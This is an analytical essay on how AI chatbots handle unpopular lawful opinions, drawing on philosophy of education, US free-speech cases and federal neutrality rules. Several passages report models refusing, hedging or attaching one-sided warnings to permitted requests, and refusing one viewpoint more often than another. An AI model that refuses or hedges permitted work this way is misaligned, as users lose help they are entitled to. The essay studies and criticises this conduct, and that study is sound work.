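Reasonable pluralism looks more promising for the lottery campaigner, because the response must include every reasonable viewpoint. But the provider has to decide how many viewpoints are reasonable, which is the formula's m. Suppose it thinks there are two reasonable ways to elect a parliament, one with a single winner in each district and the other with seats shared out according to each party's votes. Then m equals 2, and an answer that describes both is complete under the formula even though it leaves out lotteries, because the provider never counted them as reasonable. Fisher and colleagues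 take the idea from Rawls, who deliberately left "reasonable" vague.

The meaning of uniform neutrality depends on whether K and L describe users or topics. If they describe users, people in liberal and conservative areas should receive the same information about how to register to vote. A model that tells everyone that lotteries are absurd would pass this test. If K and L describe topics, the model should treat comparable topics alike. The paper's example is a model that expresses similar sentiment about Donald Trump and Barack Obama.

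Comparing topics could protect the campaigner best, because a model that writes a persuasive article arguing for elections would have to write one arguing for lotteries too. But this only works if someone thinks to compare elections with lotteries. In their own experiment, Fisher and colleagues added only left-leaning or right-leaning viewpoints to thousands of questions about political opinions.

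Patten's account of the state suggests why helping all groups equally is usually better for small groups than equally refusing to help them. A government can be neutral between leisure activities by staying out of them. It can also build a skateboard park for some people and then try to provide comparable facilities, such as swimming pools and squash courts, for others. Both treat people equally, but only the second gives skateboarders somewhere to skate. Patten connects the second approach to the rights of religious and cultural minorities.

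### Which questions should a model treat as open?

A model that presents all reasonable viewpoints needs a way to decide which questions have more than one reasonable answer. Teachers face the same decision. Philosophers of education distinguish directive teaching, in which the teacher leads pupils towards a particular answer, from nondirective teaching, in which the teacher presents the issue without taking a side.

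The simplest test of whether a question is controversial is whether people disagree about it. Robert Dearden, a philosopher of education, rejected this behavioural criterion in 1981, and *Criteria for Controversy* (Anders and Shudak, 2016) recounts his reasons. Children disagree about the capital cities of countries, but those questions have known answers. Dearden also feared that the test would reduce truth to whatever some group believes. By this standard, a few Holocaust deniers would be enough to make the Holocaust a controversial question. If the test required many people to disagree, it would exclude most minority opinions, whatever their merits.

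Dearden preferred an epistemic criterion, which the philosopher Michael Hand defended in 2008. Under it, a question is open if people can hold contrary views on it "without those views being contrary to reason". Hand argues that education should make pupils capable of rational thought, so teachers should encourage a belief only when the evidence for it is adequate. Of the classroom tests, this one is the most favourable to minority opinions, because popularity does not matter and one dissenter with a good argument can keep a question open.

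It also relies heavily on the person who applies it. *Against directive teaching in the moral Community of Inquiry* objects that teachers are prone to motivated reasoning and may pass on their biases without realising it. The problem could be worse for an AI provider, whose mistake could affect every user of the model rather than one classroom.

Other philosophers have tried to limit or soften the epistemic criterion. In *When to Teach for Belief* (2017), Tillson defends it for what he calls "momentous propositions" but rejects two of Hand's main arguments. In *The Controversy Over Controversies* (2014), Warnick and Spencer Smith argue for more flexibility and for "soft-directive" teaching. Hand still defends his position in *Revisited* (2026).

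Anders and Shudak consider a question controversial if the authoritative experts in the relevant fields cannot agree on it. Expert disagreement is easier to check than whether a view is contrary to reason, but someone still has to choose the fields. For example, the relevant experts on whether to abolish animal farming might seem to be agricultural scientists, moral philosophers or both, and these groups could give very different answers.

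A political criterion instead treats a moral question as open if the public values of a liberal democratic state do not settle it. Hand rejected this criterion because those values limit what a state may force people to do, whereas a teacher only informs and advises. His objection applies equally to a chatbot, which cannot force its users to do anything.

Public values can also change. Anders and Shudak give the example of divorce, which people once saw as a threat to family life and to the state. Later it became controversial, and now most people regard it as a free choice between adults. Under the political criterion, the question would have counted as settled both at first and now, with opposite answers. This is a serious drawback for minority opinions, because many of them are attempts to change public values.

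Diana Hess and Paula McAvoy pay more attention to current politics in *The Political Classroom*. In an interview with the education magazine Kappan, Hess separated empirical questions, which people can answer through observation or experiment, from policy questions about what to do. Whether humans are changing the climate is an empirical question with a settled answer, while how to respond is an open policy question.

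For political issues, Hess and McAvoy look for signs that a dispute is active in public life, such as ballot measures, court cases, party platforms or political movements. Teachers can check these signs without judging the arguments. But an idea, whatever its merits, can lack a party or movement because its supporters have little money or influence.

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) proposes Overton pluralism, in which a model presents the whole range of reasonable answers to a question. It is named after the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. An answer counts as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if a substantial part of the population would agree with it. An unpopular opinion can therefore qualify if there is suggestive evidence for it, but it is unclear what would count as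 evidence for a moral opinion.

Wikipedia's rule of due weight requires editors to cover each significant view in proportion to its prominence in reliable sources, not among the general public. A view that only a tiny minority holds usually belongs in an article about that view, if it belongs anywhere. This suits an encyclopedia, where readers can move between articles, but a chatbot's user may see only one answer.

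### Three opinions, several tests

Three opinions show that the choice of test matters: that COVID-19 came from a laboratory, that people should stop farming animals, and that a lottery should replace elections to parliament. Some of the verdicts below are debatable.

| Test | Laboratory origin | No animal farming | Lottery for parliament |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do people disagree? | Yes | Yes | Yes, but few take part |
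| Can competent reasoning support more than one answer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Do experts disagree? | Yes, though many lean one way | Yes, among moral philosophers | Yes, among political theorists |
| Do public values leave it open? | Not a question of values | Probably | Not if elections are a public value |
| Is it alive in politics? | Yes | Barely | Barely |
| Does due weight include it in a general overview? | Yes | Briefly, if at all | Probably not |

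Whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory is an empirical question, so it has a correct answer, even though nobody has established what it is. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's advisory group on the virus's origins said that the available evidence favoured spread from animals to people. The group could not rule out a laboratory leak, partly because China had not supplied the information it requested. A model should therefore treat the question as open without suggesting that the two explanations are equally likely.

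It also matters which claim the user means. The claim might be that a researcher accidentally caught a natural virus, or that a laboratory deliberately built a weapon. Evidence for the first doesn't support the second, and a model that treats them as one claim could make the accident sound absurd or the weapon sound plausible.

This case also shows the harm of treating a question as settled too early. In February 2021 Facebook began removing claims that the virus was man-made. It stopped in May, when governments and scientists were again seriously considering the laboratory explanation. Polls have since found that many Americans believe the laboratory explanation, so it is not a minority viewpoint in the United States in the plain sense, even if it is one among virologists.

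Abolishing animal farming is a moral proposal that evidence alone can't settle. The philosopher Tom Regan argued for ending commercial animal farming in the 1980s, and other philosophers have responded to him, so the proposal passes the epistemic test. It does badly on tests that depend on how much support a view has. In 2022, Swiss voters rejected a much milder measure, a ban on factory farming.

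Facts about animal suffering, nutrition and farm incomes matter to this debate, and a model can correct mistakes about them. But the fact that most people eat meat is weak evidence that they should. If a model gives the proposal one sentence because few people support it, the model is judging the proposal's merit by its popularity.

Supporters of replacing elections with a lottery face a different problem, because their proposal can be left out without anyone judging it unreasonable. In the United States, arguments about elections often set Republicans who want stricter identity checks against Democrats who want easier registration. If a user asks for both sides, a model can describe the two parties' positions fairly and never mention the lottery. A compromise between the parties would also omit it, because a lottery does not lie between their positions.

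Under the political criterion, the question of whether to replace elections with a lottery might even be settled in favor of elections, if holding them is one of the public values of a democracy. Supporters of a lottery would reply that the deeper value is political equality, and that a lottery gives every citizen the same chance of a seat. Whether the question is open depends on how broadly someone describes the value.

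### The problem of false balance

The main objection to including more opinions is false balance, presenting a poorly supported view as if it were as credible as a well-supported one. Fisher and colleagues warn that reasonable pluralism can mislead users in this way. They add that the quality of information may differ between viewpoints, so representing every side may require using worse sources. Hess makes the same point about schools, saying it would be "highly problematic" to have students debate whether climate change is happening.

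Models can also give balanced answers when their testers don't want them. Fisher and colleagues asked four models about statements based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and expected direct answers. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, gave several perspectives in 68.8% of its responses and avoided the question in another 16.7%. Whether this was a fault depends on how one decides which questions are open. Someone who relies on public values would want a direct answer about whether people have a right to a fair trial, while a philosopher who doubts that human rights exist might prefer several perspectives.

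A model can include an opinion without giving it equal space or implying that the evidence for it is equally strong. If a user asks where COVID-19 came from, the model can describe the laboratory explanation and the evidence for it, then explain why many specialists favour another answer. Omitting the view avoids false balance, but it leaves users who hear about it elsewhere with less information to judge it.

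The weight an opinion deserves should depend on the kind of question. On factual questions, agreement among experts is usually a good sign of where the evidence points, so a view most of them reject should get less space or a clear warning. On moral and political questions, the strength of the arguments is a better guide than the number of supporters. Many disputes involve both. For example, a model could reject a false claim about the nutrition of a vegan diet and still fully explain the moral case against farming animals.

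False balance is also mainly a danger when a user asks for an overview. Someone who requests the strongest case for replacing elections with a lottery knows the essay will be one-sided, but other people may read it without knowing what the user asked for. This is a minor problem for the lottery essay, since readers expect political writing to argue for something. It is more serious for a leaflet that disputes medical evidence, because a reader could act on a false claim and be harmed.

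Some philosophical theories would exclude certain opinions for a different reason, no matter how well people argue for them. According to Lehning, Rawls wanted the state to give people an equal opportunity to pursue any "permissible" idea of the good life, which excluded ideas that conflict with his principles of justice. Patten sees no reason for the state to be neutral towards ideas that are hostile to other people's self-determination. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a principle that requires neutrality only between ideals that reason cannot rank as better or worse.

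Arguing that women should lose the vote is lawful in Britain, but a state that followed Patten would not have to give that idea equal support. These theories concern what a state should promote, not what people may say. A provider that adopted them could leave the proposal out of a list of reasonable options and still help a user write an essay in its favour. Neutrality can therefore cover fewer opinions in overviews than in writing help.

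Even with sensible rules, a model can't mention every perspective. Fisher and colleagues point out that long lists of perspectives can overload readers and include irrelevant material. A model could instead describe the main positions, then use one sentence to note that others exist and offer to explain them.

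## Telling a neutral rule from viewpoint discrimination

Equal treatment is easier to check than neutral aims or equal effects, but people can still disagree about whether a particular rule treats opinions equally. A ban on election leaflets applies to every party, and a ban on insulting religious believers also applies to everyone, but the second mostly restricts people who dislike a religion. US courts have developed distinctions for such cases because the First Amendment prohibits laws "abridging the freedom of speech".

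That prohibition binds governments, not companies, so a user cannot invoke it against a provider whose chatbot refuses to write their leaflet. But anyone can use the courts' distinctions to analyse a provider's rules without implying that the provider has broken the law.

### Rules about content, subjects and opinions

Some rules apply regardless of what a speaker says, while others apply only to speech on a certain subject. Viewpoint discrimination restricts speech because of the opinion it expresses, while allowing other opinions on the same subject. For each type, the table gives a city's rule for vans with loudspeakers and a similar rule for a chatbot.

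| What the rule depends on | City | Chatbot | How US courts treat the city's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing the speaker says | No loudspeaker vans after 10 p.m. | No more than 50 posts per user per day | They apply a less demanding test |
| The subject | No loudspeaker vans for political speech | No posts about elections | They usually apply strict scrutiny |
| The opinion | No loudspeaker vans for criticism of the mayor | No posts criticising the government | They almost never allow it |

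Under strict scrutiny, the government must prove that a restriction is narrowly tailored to serve a compelling interest. Few restrictions pass.

In *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2015) considered an Arizona town whose rules for outdoor signs depended on the sign's message. Signs expressing general ideas could measure 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely, while signs directing people to a non-profit group's event could measure only six square feet and had to come down within an hour after the event. A small church with no building used such signs to tell people where it was meeting, and officials cited it twice. The town replied that it had nothing against the church and that its code favoured no viewpoint.

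The justices ruled unanimously against the town, according to MTSU's online reference article *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*. The majority held that the code was content-based because its limits depended on a sign's message. Good motives could not save the code, since a later official who disliked the church's teachings could use it against the church.

In *Rosenberger v. Rector and Visitors of the University of Virginia* (1995), the U.S. Supreme Court considered whether a university had excluded a subject or a viewpoint. The university charged each full-time student $14 a semester and used the money to pay printers and other contractors for student groups. It refused to pay $5,862 for *Wide Awake*, a magazine that discussed racism, stress and eating disorders from a Christian perspective. Its guidelines excluded any activity that promoted a belief about "a deity or an ultimate reality", which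 the university argued was an exclusion of religion as a subject. The Court ruled that the university had rejected the magazine's perspective, because the fund supported the subjects that the magazine discussed.

The dissenting justices objected that the guidelines excluded atheists as well as believers and therefore took no side. The majority answered that debates have more than two sides, and that silencing several of them leaves the debate "skewed in multiple ways". This matters for small minorities, because a chatbot that wrote for the two largest parties and refused everyone else would discriminate by viewpoint even though it treated left and right identically.

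A rule can also favour one side by forbidding only some insults. In 1990 teenagers burned a cross in the yard of a black family in St. Paul, Minnesota. The city could have prosecuted one of them for arson, but it used an ordinance against symbols that arouse anger or alarm "on the basis of race, color, creed, religion, or gender". Minnesota's highest court read the ordinance as covering only "fighting words", insults so provocative that the First Amendment does not protect them.

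The U.S. Supreme Court struck the ordinance down anyway in 1992. In WashU's extracts from *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul*, Justice Antonin Scalia explained that the ordinance still allowed fighting words about someone's politics or union membership. It also let one side of an argument about religious tolerance insult "anti-Catholic bigots" but barred the other from insulting "papists". He thought the city could ban fighting words in general, but not only those on topics it had chosen.

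A rule that applies to everyone can still discriminate by viewpoint. Simon Tam wanted to register his band's name, The Slants, as a trademark. The name is a slur against people of Asian descent that Tam hoped to turn into a badge of pride. The trademark office refused under a law against marks that "disparage" people, institutions or beliefs. In *Matal v. Tam* (2017; text at FindLaw), all eight justices who took part sided with Tam, but they divided four to four on some of the reasoning. Justice Samuel Alito accepted that the law protected Democrats and Republicans, capitalists and socialists alike, but still considered it viewpoint discrimination because "Giving offense is a viewpoint". Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other four, added that forbidding all sides to criticise their opponents makes a law more viewpoint-based.

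### Does the doctrine suit a company?

A provider has free speech rights of its own, and its users can go elsewhere. *The Disintegration of Free Speech* (2026) argues that US courts will probably strike down laws regulating how platforms moderate content, because existing doctrine protects moderation as editorial judgment. The Supreme Court broadly took that view of social media feeds in *Moody v. NetChoice* in 2024. A provider that won't write against the monarchy might therefore seem no more discriminatory than a newspaper that turns down an article or a socialist magazine that doesn't publish conservatives.

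The comparison would work better if providers presented their chatbots as partisan, but several promise to help users argue for a wide range of views. A company's legal right to favour some opinions does not settle whether it is favouring them. However, Fisher and colleagues count companies' free speech rights among the reasons neutrality may be undesirable.

*Rosenberger* offers a way to adapt the doctrine to chatbots. The U.S. Supreme Court allowed a university to choose among viewpoints when it speaks for itself, such as when it decides what to teach, but not when it pays to encourage a variety of views from private speakers. A chatbot does something like both. If a woman in Britain asks whether the country should keep its monarchy, the answer resembles the provider's own speech. If she asks for a post to publish under her name, the provider is more like the university fund that paid the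 printer. The doctrine therefore applies better to help with writing than to answers to questions.

The courts' suspicion of rules that restrict subjects is less useful for judging companies. A bank's assistant that discusses only banking harms nobody. Even a government may limit the subjects discussed in a facility it has opened for a particular purpose, if the limits are reasonable and do not discriminate among viewpoints. A similar standard would let a provider design a product for one purpose, as long as the product treated opinions alike within that purpose.

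### Unequal treatment and unequal effect

A ban on outdoor fires stops protesters from burning flags outside. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), a ruling about counselling for minors, Justice Neil Gorsuch gave such a ban as an example of a law that does not need strict scrutiny. The ban applies regardless of the message a fire conveys. It burdens flag-burners more than people who protest with placards, but it treats everyone who wants to light a fire the same.

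A chatbot can produce a large gap in the same way. Suppose that 1,000 British republicans and 1,000 monarchists ask for help with a demonstration, and the provider forbids help with trespassing. If 200 of the republicans and 20 of the monarchists ask for help climbing into the palace gardens, a model that applies the rule perfectly will refuse 20% of the republicans and 2% of the monarchists, even though it would refuse that request from anyone.

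Equal refusal rates can also hide viewpoint discrimination. If 1,000 monarchists and 1,000 republicans ask a model for help, and 100 of the monarchists but none of the republicans want help with trespassing, the model could refuse those 100 monarchists and also refuse 100 republicans who only want a speech. Both groups would have a refusal rate of 10%, but the republicans would have been refused because of their opinion.

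An uneven refusal rate therefore doesn't prove that a rule is biased or that there was bad intent behind it. The Oversight Board warned that applications built on the models it tested could be "inadvertently" spreading repressive governments' restrictions on speech. A gap in refusal rates is still a reason to investigate with pairs of opposing requests.

### Five questions about a rule

The court cases suggest five questions to ask about a provider's rule or a model's refusal:

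1. Would the decision change if only the side were swapped?
2. Is the stated reason independent of the opinion?
3. Does the rule apply to all opinions that carry the same risk?
4. Would a narrower rule do?
5. Is the stated rule the one that the model follows?

*Chiles v. Salazar* shows how to test a rule by swapping the viewpoint it restricts. In 2019 Colorado prohibited licensed counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to support a minor's exploration of identity or gender transition. Kaley Chiles, a counsellor who only talks with her clients, challenged the law as it applied to her. Eight of the nine justices held that it discriminated by viewpoint and sent the case back to the lower courts for stricter review. Justice Elena Kagan imagined a "mirror image" law that banned affirming therapy instead, and wrote that the First Amendment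 would apply to it in the same way.

Swapping left for right can miss some viewpoint discrimination. A model that refuses to criticise any politician passes that test, but Kennedy pointed out in *Matal* that a law is not neutral if it lets people praise officials but not condemn them. A tester should therefore also swap criticism for praise. If the opinion is rare, the tester should compare it with the common positions on the same subject as well as with its direct opposite.

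The question about reasons comes from *Reed*. US courts treat a law as content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what people say, even if the law's wording ignores content. A provider can explain a ban on publishing home addresses without mentioning anyone's politics. "Users would find this offensive" is a weaker reason, because it depends on what the audience thinks of the opinion. Kennedy rejected the government's attempt to rely on the audience's reaction. The problem is worse for uncommon opinions, which can offend people partly because they are unfamiliar.

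The comparison of risks comes from *R.A.V.*, where the city had banned some insults but not others that were just as vicious. If a provider refuses posts about one cause because they attract harassment, it should also refuse posts about any other cause that attract as much harassment.

The question about narrower rules comes from strict scrutiny, and vague policies often do badly on it. *That Violates My Policies* (2025), by the think tank The Future of Free Speech, describes the group's 2024 review of six leading AI systems, which found that excessively broad and vague rules often led to undue restrictions. Here "narrower" means restricting opinions less, which can require covering more kinds of speech. A general ban on fighting words would have covered more insults than St. Paul's ordinance, but it would not have singled out any topic.

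A neutral rule can serve as an excuse for viewpoint discrimination. In the Oversight Board's tests, some models cited a rule against criticising named leaders but applied it only to certain leaders.

The answers need to be weighed together. A decision that changes after a swap is the clearest sign of viewpoint discrimination, but a real difference in risk can justify the change. A rule can also pass the swap test and still restrict much more speech than it needs to. Four invented rules show how to weigh the answers in harder cases.

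### A ban on all campaign material

A provider might refuse to write anything that supports or opposes a candidate, party or ballot measure. Green, Conservative and independent candidates would all receive the same refusal, so the rule restricts a subject and does not discriminate by viewpoint. A US city would still have to justify such a rule under strict scrutiny. The University of Virginia's fund similarly did not pay for electioneering or lobbying, but its guidelines allowed payments to groups with unpopular positions.

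Suppose the provider bans campaign material to stop people from flooding voters with machine-written messages. That reason does not depend on the opinions in the messages. However, the ban would not stop a trade association from using the chatbot to flood newspapers with letters about a new tax, because no one is voting on the tax. A limit on the number of messages would address both cases and still let a candidate have one leaflet. The ban therefore restricts more than it needs to and still misses some mass messaging, but neither fault shows that the provider favours a side.

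The definition of "campaign material" could still favour whoever is in power. The model may treat a government department's leaflet on how its new railway will benefit the region as public information, but treat an opposition leaflet on why the railway is a waste of money as campaigning. Both leaflets try to influence the same voters. A tester who swapped only left and right might miss this difference, so it is worth swapping government and opposition too.

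### A hate rule that protects some groups

Another provider forbids insults based on race, religion, sex or disability, but allows insults based on politics, occupation or wealth. Two users are arguing about public money for Catholic schools. One wants a leaflet calling opponents of the schools bigots, and the other wants one calling Catholics fools. The model writes only the first. Swapping the sides changes the decision, and Scalia objected to the St. Paul ordinance for the same reason.

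The provider could say that the groups on its list face more violence and discrimination than landlords or accountants. St. Paul made a similar argument. The Court agreed that protecting such groups was a compelling interest, but held that a ban not limited to the chosen topics would have protected them equally well. Justice Byron White agreed that the ordinance was unconstitutional but rejected this reasoning. He thought a government that may ban a whole category of worthless speech may also ban only the worst part of it. His argument is more persuasive when applied to a company, since a refusal harms the user much less than a prosecution would.

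Extending the rule to every group would remove the favouritism but restrict far more criticism. Alito noted in *Matal* that the trademark law would have blocked "Down with racists" and "Slavery is an evil institution", and he called it a "happy-talk clause". A chatbot with an equally broad rule could not help users condemn racists or slavery.

A better rule might forbid threats, slurs and dehumanising language about anyone, while leaving opinions alone. A tester could check whether a model follows it by requesting the same opinion in polite words. A model that refuses an insulting leaflet against funding Catholic schools but writes a courteous one is restricting insults, while a model that refuses both is restricting the opinion. American courts would be less likely to accept this distinction, because Kennedy wrote that viewpoint neutrality also protects a speaker's choice of how to present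 an argument. Still, a provider that allows the argument in any civil form leaves the user considerable freedom to make it.

### A misinformation rule on a disputed fact

Suppose regulators have found a pesticide safe for bees at approved doses, and some researchers dispute the finding. A provider forbids claims that contradict the regulators. The model writes an article for the manufacturer but refuses one for a beekeeper who believes the pesticide is killing her bees.

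The swap changes the decision here, but that alone does not show that the rule is unfair, because the evidence may favour one side. A tester can learn more by asking the model to write exaggerated claims for both sides. The manufacturer, for example, might want to claim that the pesticide has never harmed a bee, which goes well beyond what the regulators found. If the model corrects the beekeeper's claims but not this one, it is favouring the manufacturer rather than applying the same standard of accuracy to both.

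Expert consensus can also change, so providers have good reason to review their rules as the evidence changes. In *Chiles*, Gorsuch pointed out that the American Psychiatric Association once considered homosexuality a mental disorder. A law requiring counsellors to follow expert opinion at that time could have stopped them from affirming gay clients. This example does not show that dissenters are generally right, and the evidence against many rejected claims is overwhelming.

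Gorsuch also contrasted Colorado's law with malpractice suits, in which a patient must prove that a breach of duty caused an injury. An AI provider can't wait until someone gets hurt, but it could refuse only false claims that are likely to cause serious harm, such as the claim that the pesticide is safe to drink. The model could write the beekeeper's article, describe the regulators' finding accurately and refuse to invent studies. If she also wants to argue that the country should ban the pesticide until scientists know more, the misinformation rule gives no reason to refuse, because that is an opinion about policy.

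### A warning on one side only

A model can also do what both sides ask but add a warning to only one of the responses. *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026) examined how models respond to questions about books that people have formally challenged in the United States. The models mostly did not refuse, but the amount of warning and hedging varied with the type of book and depended heavily on how the question was framed. Western and Chinese models behaved similarly. The study compared kinds of book, not opposing opinions, so it is only indirect evidence about warnings on political views. Still, it suggests that testers should word paired requests as similarly as possible.

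If someone requests essays for and against legalising assisted dying, the model might add a helpline number only to the essay in favour. This is reasonable if only that essay describes suicide in detail, but if both do, both should include the number. A note that "many people consider this view dangerous" would be harder to defend, because it responds to the opinion rather than to anything in the essay that could harm a reader.

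For commercial speech such as advertising, US courts are more lenient towards laws that make businesses disclose "factual, noncontroversial information" than towards laws that make them deliver the government's message. By analogy, a helpline number is much easier to justify than an unrequested rebuttal of one side's argument. The provider could also put any warning in the model's message to the user instead of in the essay, so that the user would see it but not have to remove it before publishing.

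### Who decides that two opinions carry equal risk?

A tester can use the five questions to decide what to compare, but not to measure how dangerous an opinion is. The majority in *Chiles* saw the law as allowing one opinion and banning its opposite. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the only dissenter, saw it as banning a treatment that the medical profession broadly considers ineffective and harmful. If she is right about the harm, the two kinds of therapy carry different risks, and a state has a good reason to treat them differently.

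A critic of the ruling asked on SCOTUSblog whether a state could still prohibit therapists from advising patients to commit suicide. Such a law would fail the swap, because therapists could still advise patients against suicide. Yet hardly anyone would want a therapist or a chatbot to treat the two kinds of advice alike. The critic conceded that the law might survive strict scrutiny. Even so, the example shows that a rule can be right even if it fails the swap, and that someone has to decide when this is the case.

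For a chatbot, the provider normally makes that decision. Expert opinion and public surveys would both be unreliable guides to the risk of views that few people hold. In a US court, the government would have to produce evidence that its restriction was necessary, and the other side could challenge that evidence. A provider has no such duty to its users, but it could publish its evidence of harm so that outsiders could check whether it had judged similar opinions consistently.

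Evidence about rare opinions is also scarce. A provider can look at decades of campaigning by large parties to estimate how often their material leads to violence. It has almost no such record for a few dozen people who want members of parliament to be chosen by lottery. It might instead judge them by their resemblance to more familiar groups, such as armed movements that also want to end elections.

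The provider also decides what counts as the subject, which can determine the result of the swap. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged in *Rosenberger* that the line between a subject and a viewpoint is "not a precise one". If the subject is how to choose a parliament, the lottery is one opinion among several, and refusing to argue for it while arguing for elections is viewpoint discrimination. But a provider that calls the subject "abolishing elections" can refuse every request on it and say it has not taken a side.

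## Private providers' freedom and governments' demands for neutral AI

A provider can discriminate against an opinion without breaking any law, so people who object often argue that companies with so much influence over what people write and read have a moral duty to give fair treatment to unpopular lawful opinions. Defenders of the companies answer that a private business may decide what its product will write. Since 2025 the US government has made neutrality a condition of buying AI models, but critics doubt that its definition of neutrality is neutral.

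### Do providers owe unpopular opinions a hearing?

The argument for a duty has four premises:

1. AI models are becoming a main means of writing and finding information.
2. A few companies provide most of the models that people use.
3. Those companies have similar rules, so an opinion that one model restricts will probably fare no better with another.
4. Whoever controls an important means of communication should not shut out lawful opinions.

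President Donald Trump's Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), begins with a prediction close to the first premise, that AI will play a critical role in how Americans learn, consume information and go about their lives. Still, someone whose request a model refuses can use any older method. The woman in Britain who wants to abolish the monarchy can write her own post, as republicans did long before chatbots. She loses some time, and the loss is greater for someone who writes poorly or whose opponents all have skilled help. Readers are more exposed, because search engines now place model-written summaries above their links, so someone can get a model's account of a debate without choosing to ask for it.

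The usual reply to the second premise is that users can switch to another chatbot, which takes a minute to try. They can also use open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that others can run and modify them. Once someone has a copy, the developer can't tighten its rules or cut off access, and smaller companies rent out such models to people without the necessary hardware. But open weights don't guarantee a permissive model. In The Future of Free Speech's test, the open-weight Llama 4 wrote nearly all of the requested Facebook posts, while Qwen3, also open-weight, wrote fewer than half. Users can retrain a model to refuse less, though a small campaign may not know how.

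The argument depends heavily on its third premise. Suppose six providers each refuse 30% of requests to defend unpopular opinions. If their refusals were independent, all six would refuse a given request about 0.07% of the time (0.3⁶). If they all followed an identical rule, they would all refuse it 30% of the time. The real figure lies between these. Seven of the eight providers in The Future of Free Speech's policy review had rules against hate speech, which suggests similarity, but the share of requested posts that their models wrote ranged from 40% to 100%. A user refused by one model will therefore often find another that helps. However, the posts concerned well-known controversies, and providers might agree more closely about an opinion that almost nobody defends.

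The fourth premise is a moral claim, and its supporters often compare providers to telephone companies, which must connect calls whatever the callers believe. The comparison supports a duty not to close someone's account because of their politics. It gives weaker support to a duty to write what users request, because a telephone company carries the caller's words while a model composes new ones. A provider might reasonably object to composing a lawful argument that it finds repugnant.

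A universal duty of neutrality could also reduce the variety of models. One of Fisher and colleagues' techniques for approximating neutrality is to have many models with different biases. A Catholic model and a socialist model could each be useful to people who know its bias, but a rule that every model must be neutral would forbid both.

These objections are weaker against a limited duty. A large provider of a general-purpose chatbot should argue for any lawful opinion or state clearly which ones it excludes, especially if it has promised to argue any side. A small or openly partisan provider has a much weaker duty. The duty to readers is also stronger than the argument about switching suggests, because readers may not notice that they have a reason to switch.

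### What US courts have decided

Turning such a duty into law would be difficult in the United States. In 2021 Florida and Texas passed laws limiting how large social media platforms could moderate posts. The Texas law barred platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent the challenges to both laws back to the lower courts, because those courts had not considered everything the laws might cover.

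The majority nevertheless explained how the First Amendment applies to products such as Facebook's main feed and YouTube's home page. A platform that selects and arranges other people's posts under its own content standards engages in expression, much like a newspaper editor. Texas wanted a better balance of opinions on the platforms, but the majority held that a government may not override private editorial choices to achieve it. Justice Elena Kagan wrote that it was no job for government "to 'un-bias' what it thinks biased". A state law requiring every chatbot to give lotteries as much space as elections would probably meet the same objection.

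The majority in *Moody* did not decide whether private messaging or other services are expressive, and it set aside feeds that respond only to users' behaviour without applying any content standards. In a separate opinion, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether a platform still makes an expressive choice if it tells an AI system to remove "hateful" posts and leaves the system to determine what that means. Chatbots raise the same difficulty. A model's answers reflect human choices when it follows detailed instructions that its provider wrote, but they may reflect nobody's choices when it has picked up a slant from its training text by accident. A provider that slants its model deliberately may therefore have a stronger claim to constitutional protection than one whose model is slanted by mistake.

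The courts have said little about whether a model's output is protected speech. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued over the death of her 14-year-old son, who had talked extensively with a companion chatbot. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage of the case, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive information. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

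Legal protection for speech is clearer when a person uses AI to express something. In *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), a man who made parody videos challenged a California law against deceptive AI-altered election content, and a federal judge blocked most of the law. By the same reasoning, a government that punished someone for publishing a chatbot's essay would restrict that person's speech, whether or not the model's output counts as speech on its own.

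*NRA v. Vullo* (2024) concerns governments that suppress speech through private companies. The National Rifle Association alleged that New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, had offered to overlook insurers' unrelated violations if they stopped doing business with the group. The Supreme Court held unanimously that this conduct, if proven, would violate the First Amendment. Officials may criticise a company and try to persuade it, but they may not threaten it with legal penalties to suppress opinions they dislike. The Court did not decide whether the allegations were true, and an appeals court later found Vullo immune from the suit.

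A senator can safely call a chatbot biased in public, but a regulator takes a legal risk by threatening to investigate a provider unless its model stops defending some cause. Legal protection against such threats works best when somebody is willing to sue, and a provider has little commercial reason to sue over an opinion that few of its customers hold.

### The federal neutrality rules

The federal government has avoided a direct clash with *Moody* by regulating its own purchases. Trump's executive order of 23 July 2025 told agencies to buy only large language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully, put accuracy and objectivity first, and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be "neutral, nonpartisan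 tools" that do not manipulate responses in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

Under the neutrality principle, developers may not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's outputs unless the user prompts those judgments or can readily see them. A model can therefore still write a one-sided essay on request. Vendors can meet the transparency requirement by disclosing system prompts, specifications or evaluations. The budget office had to allow vendors different approaches.

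The order cites several failures, including an image model that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Pope and the Founding Fathers, and another model that refused to celebrate the achievements of white people but celebrated those of people of other races. Swapping the groups is a fair way to expose the second failure, which anyone who wants equal treatment could object to.

The White House budget office told agencies how to apply the principles in December 2025. Memorandum M-26-04, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director, Russell Vought (2025), repeats both principles but drops the reference to DEI. It relies mainly on documentation from vendors. Agencies must ask vendors for an acceptable use policy, summaries of the model or its data, user guides and a way to report outputs that violate the principles.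 If they need more, they can ask which outputs the filters restrict, what the system prompt contains and how the model performed on bias tests, such as pairs of political prompts. The memorandum exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply the principles there too.

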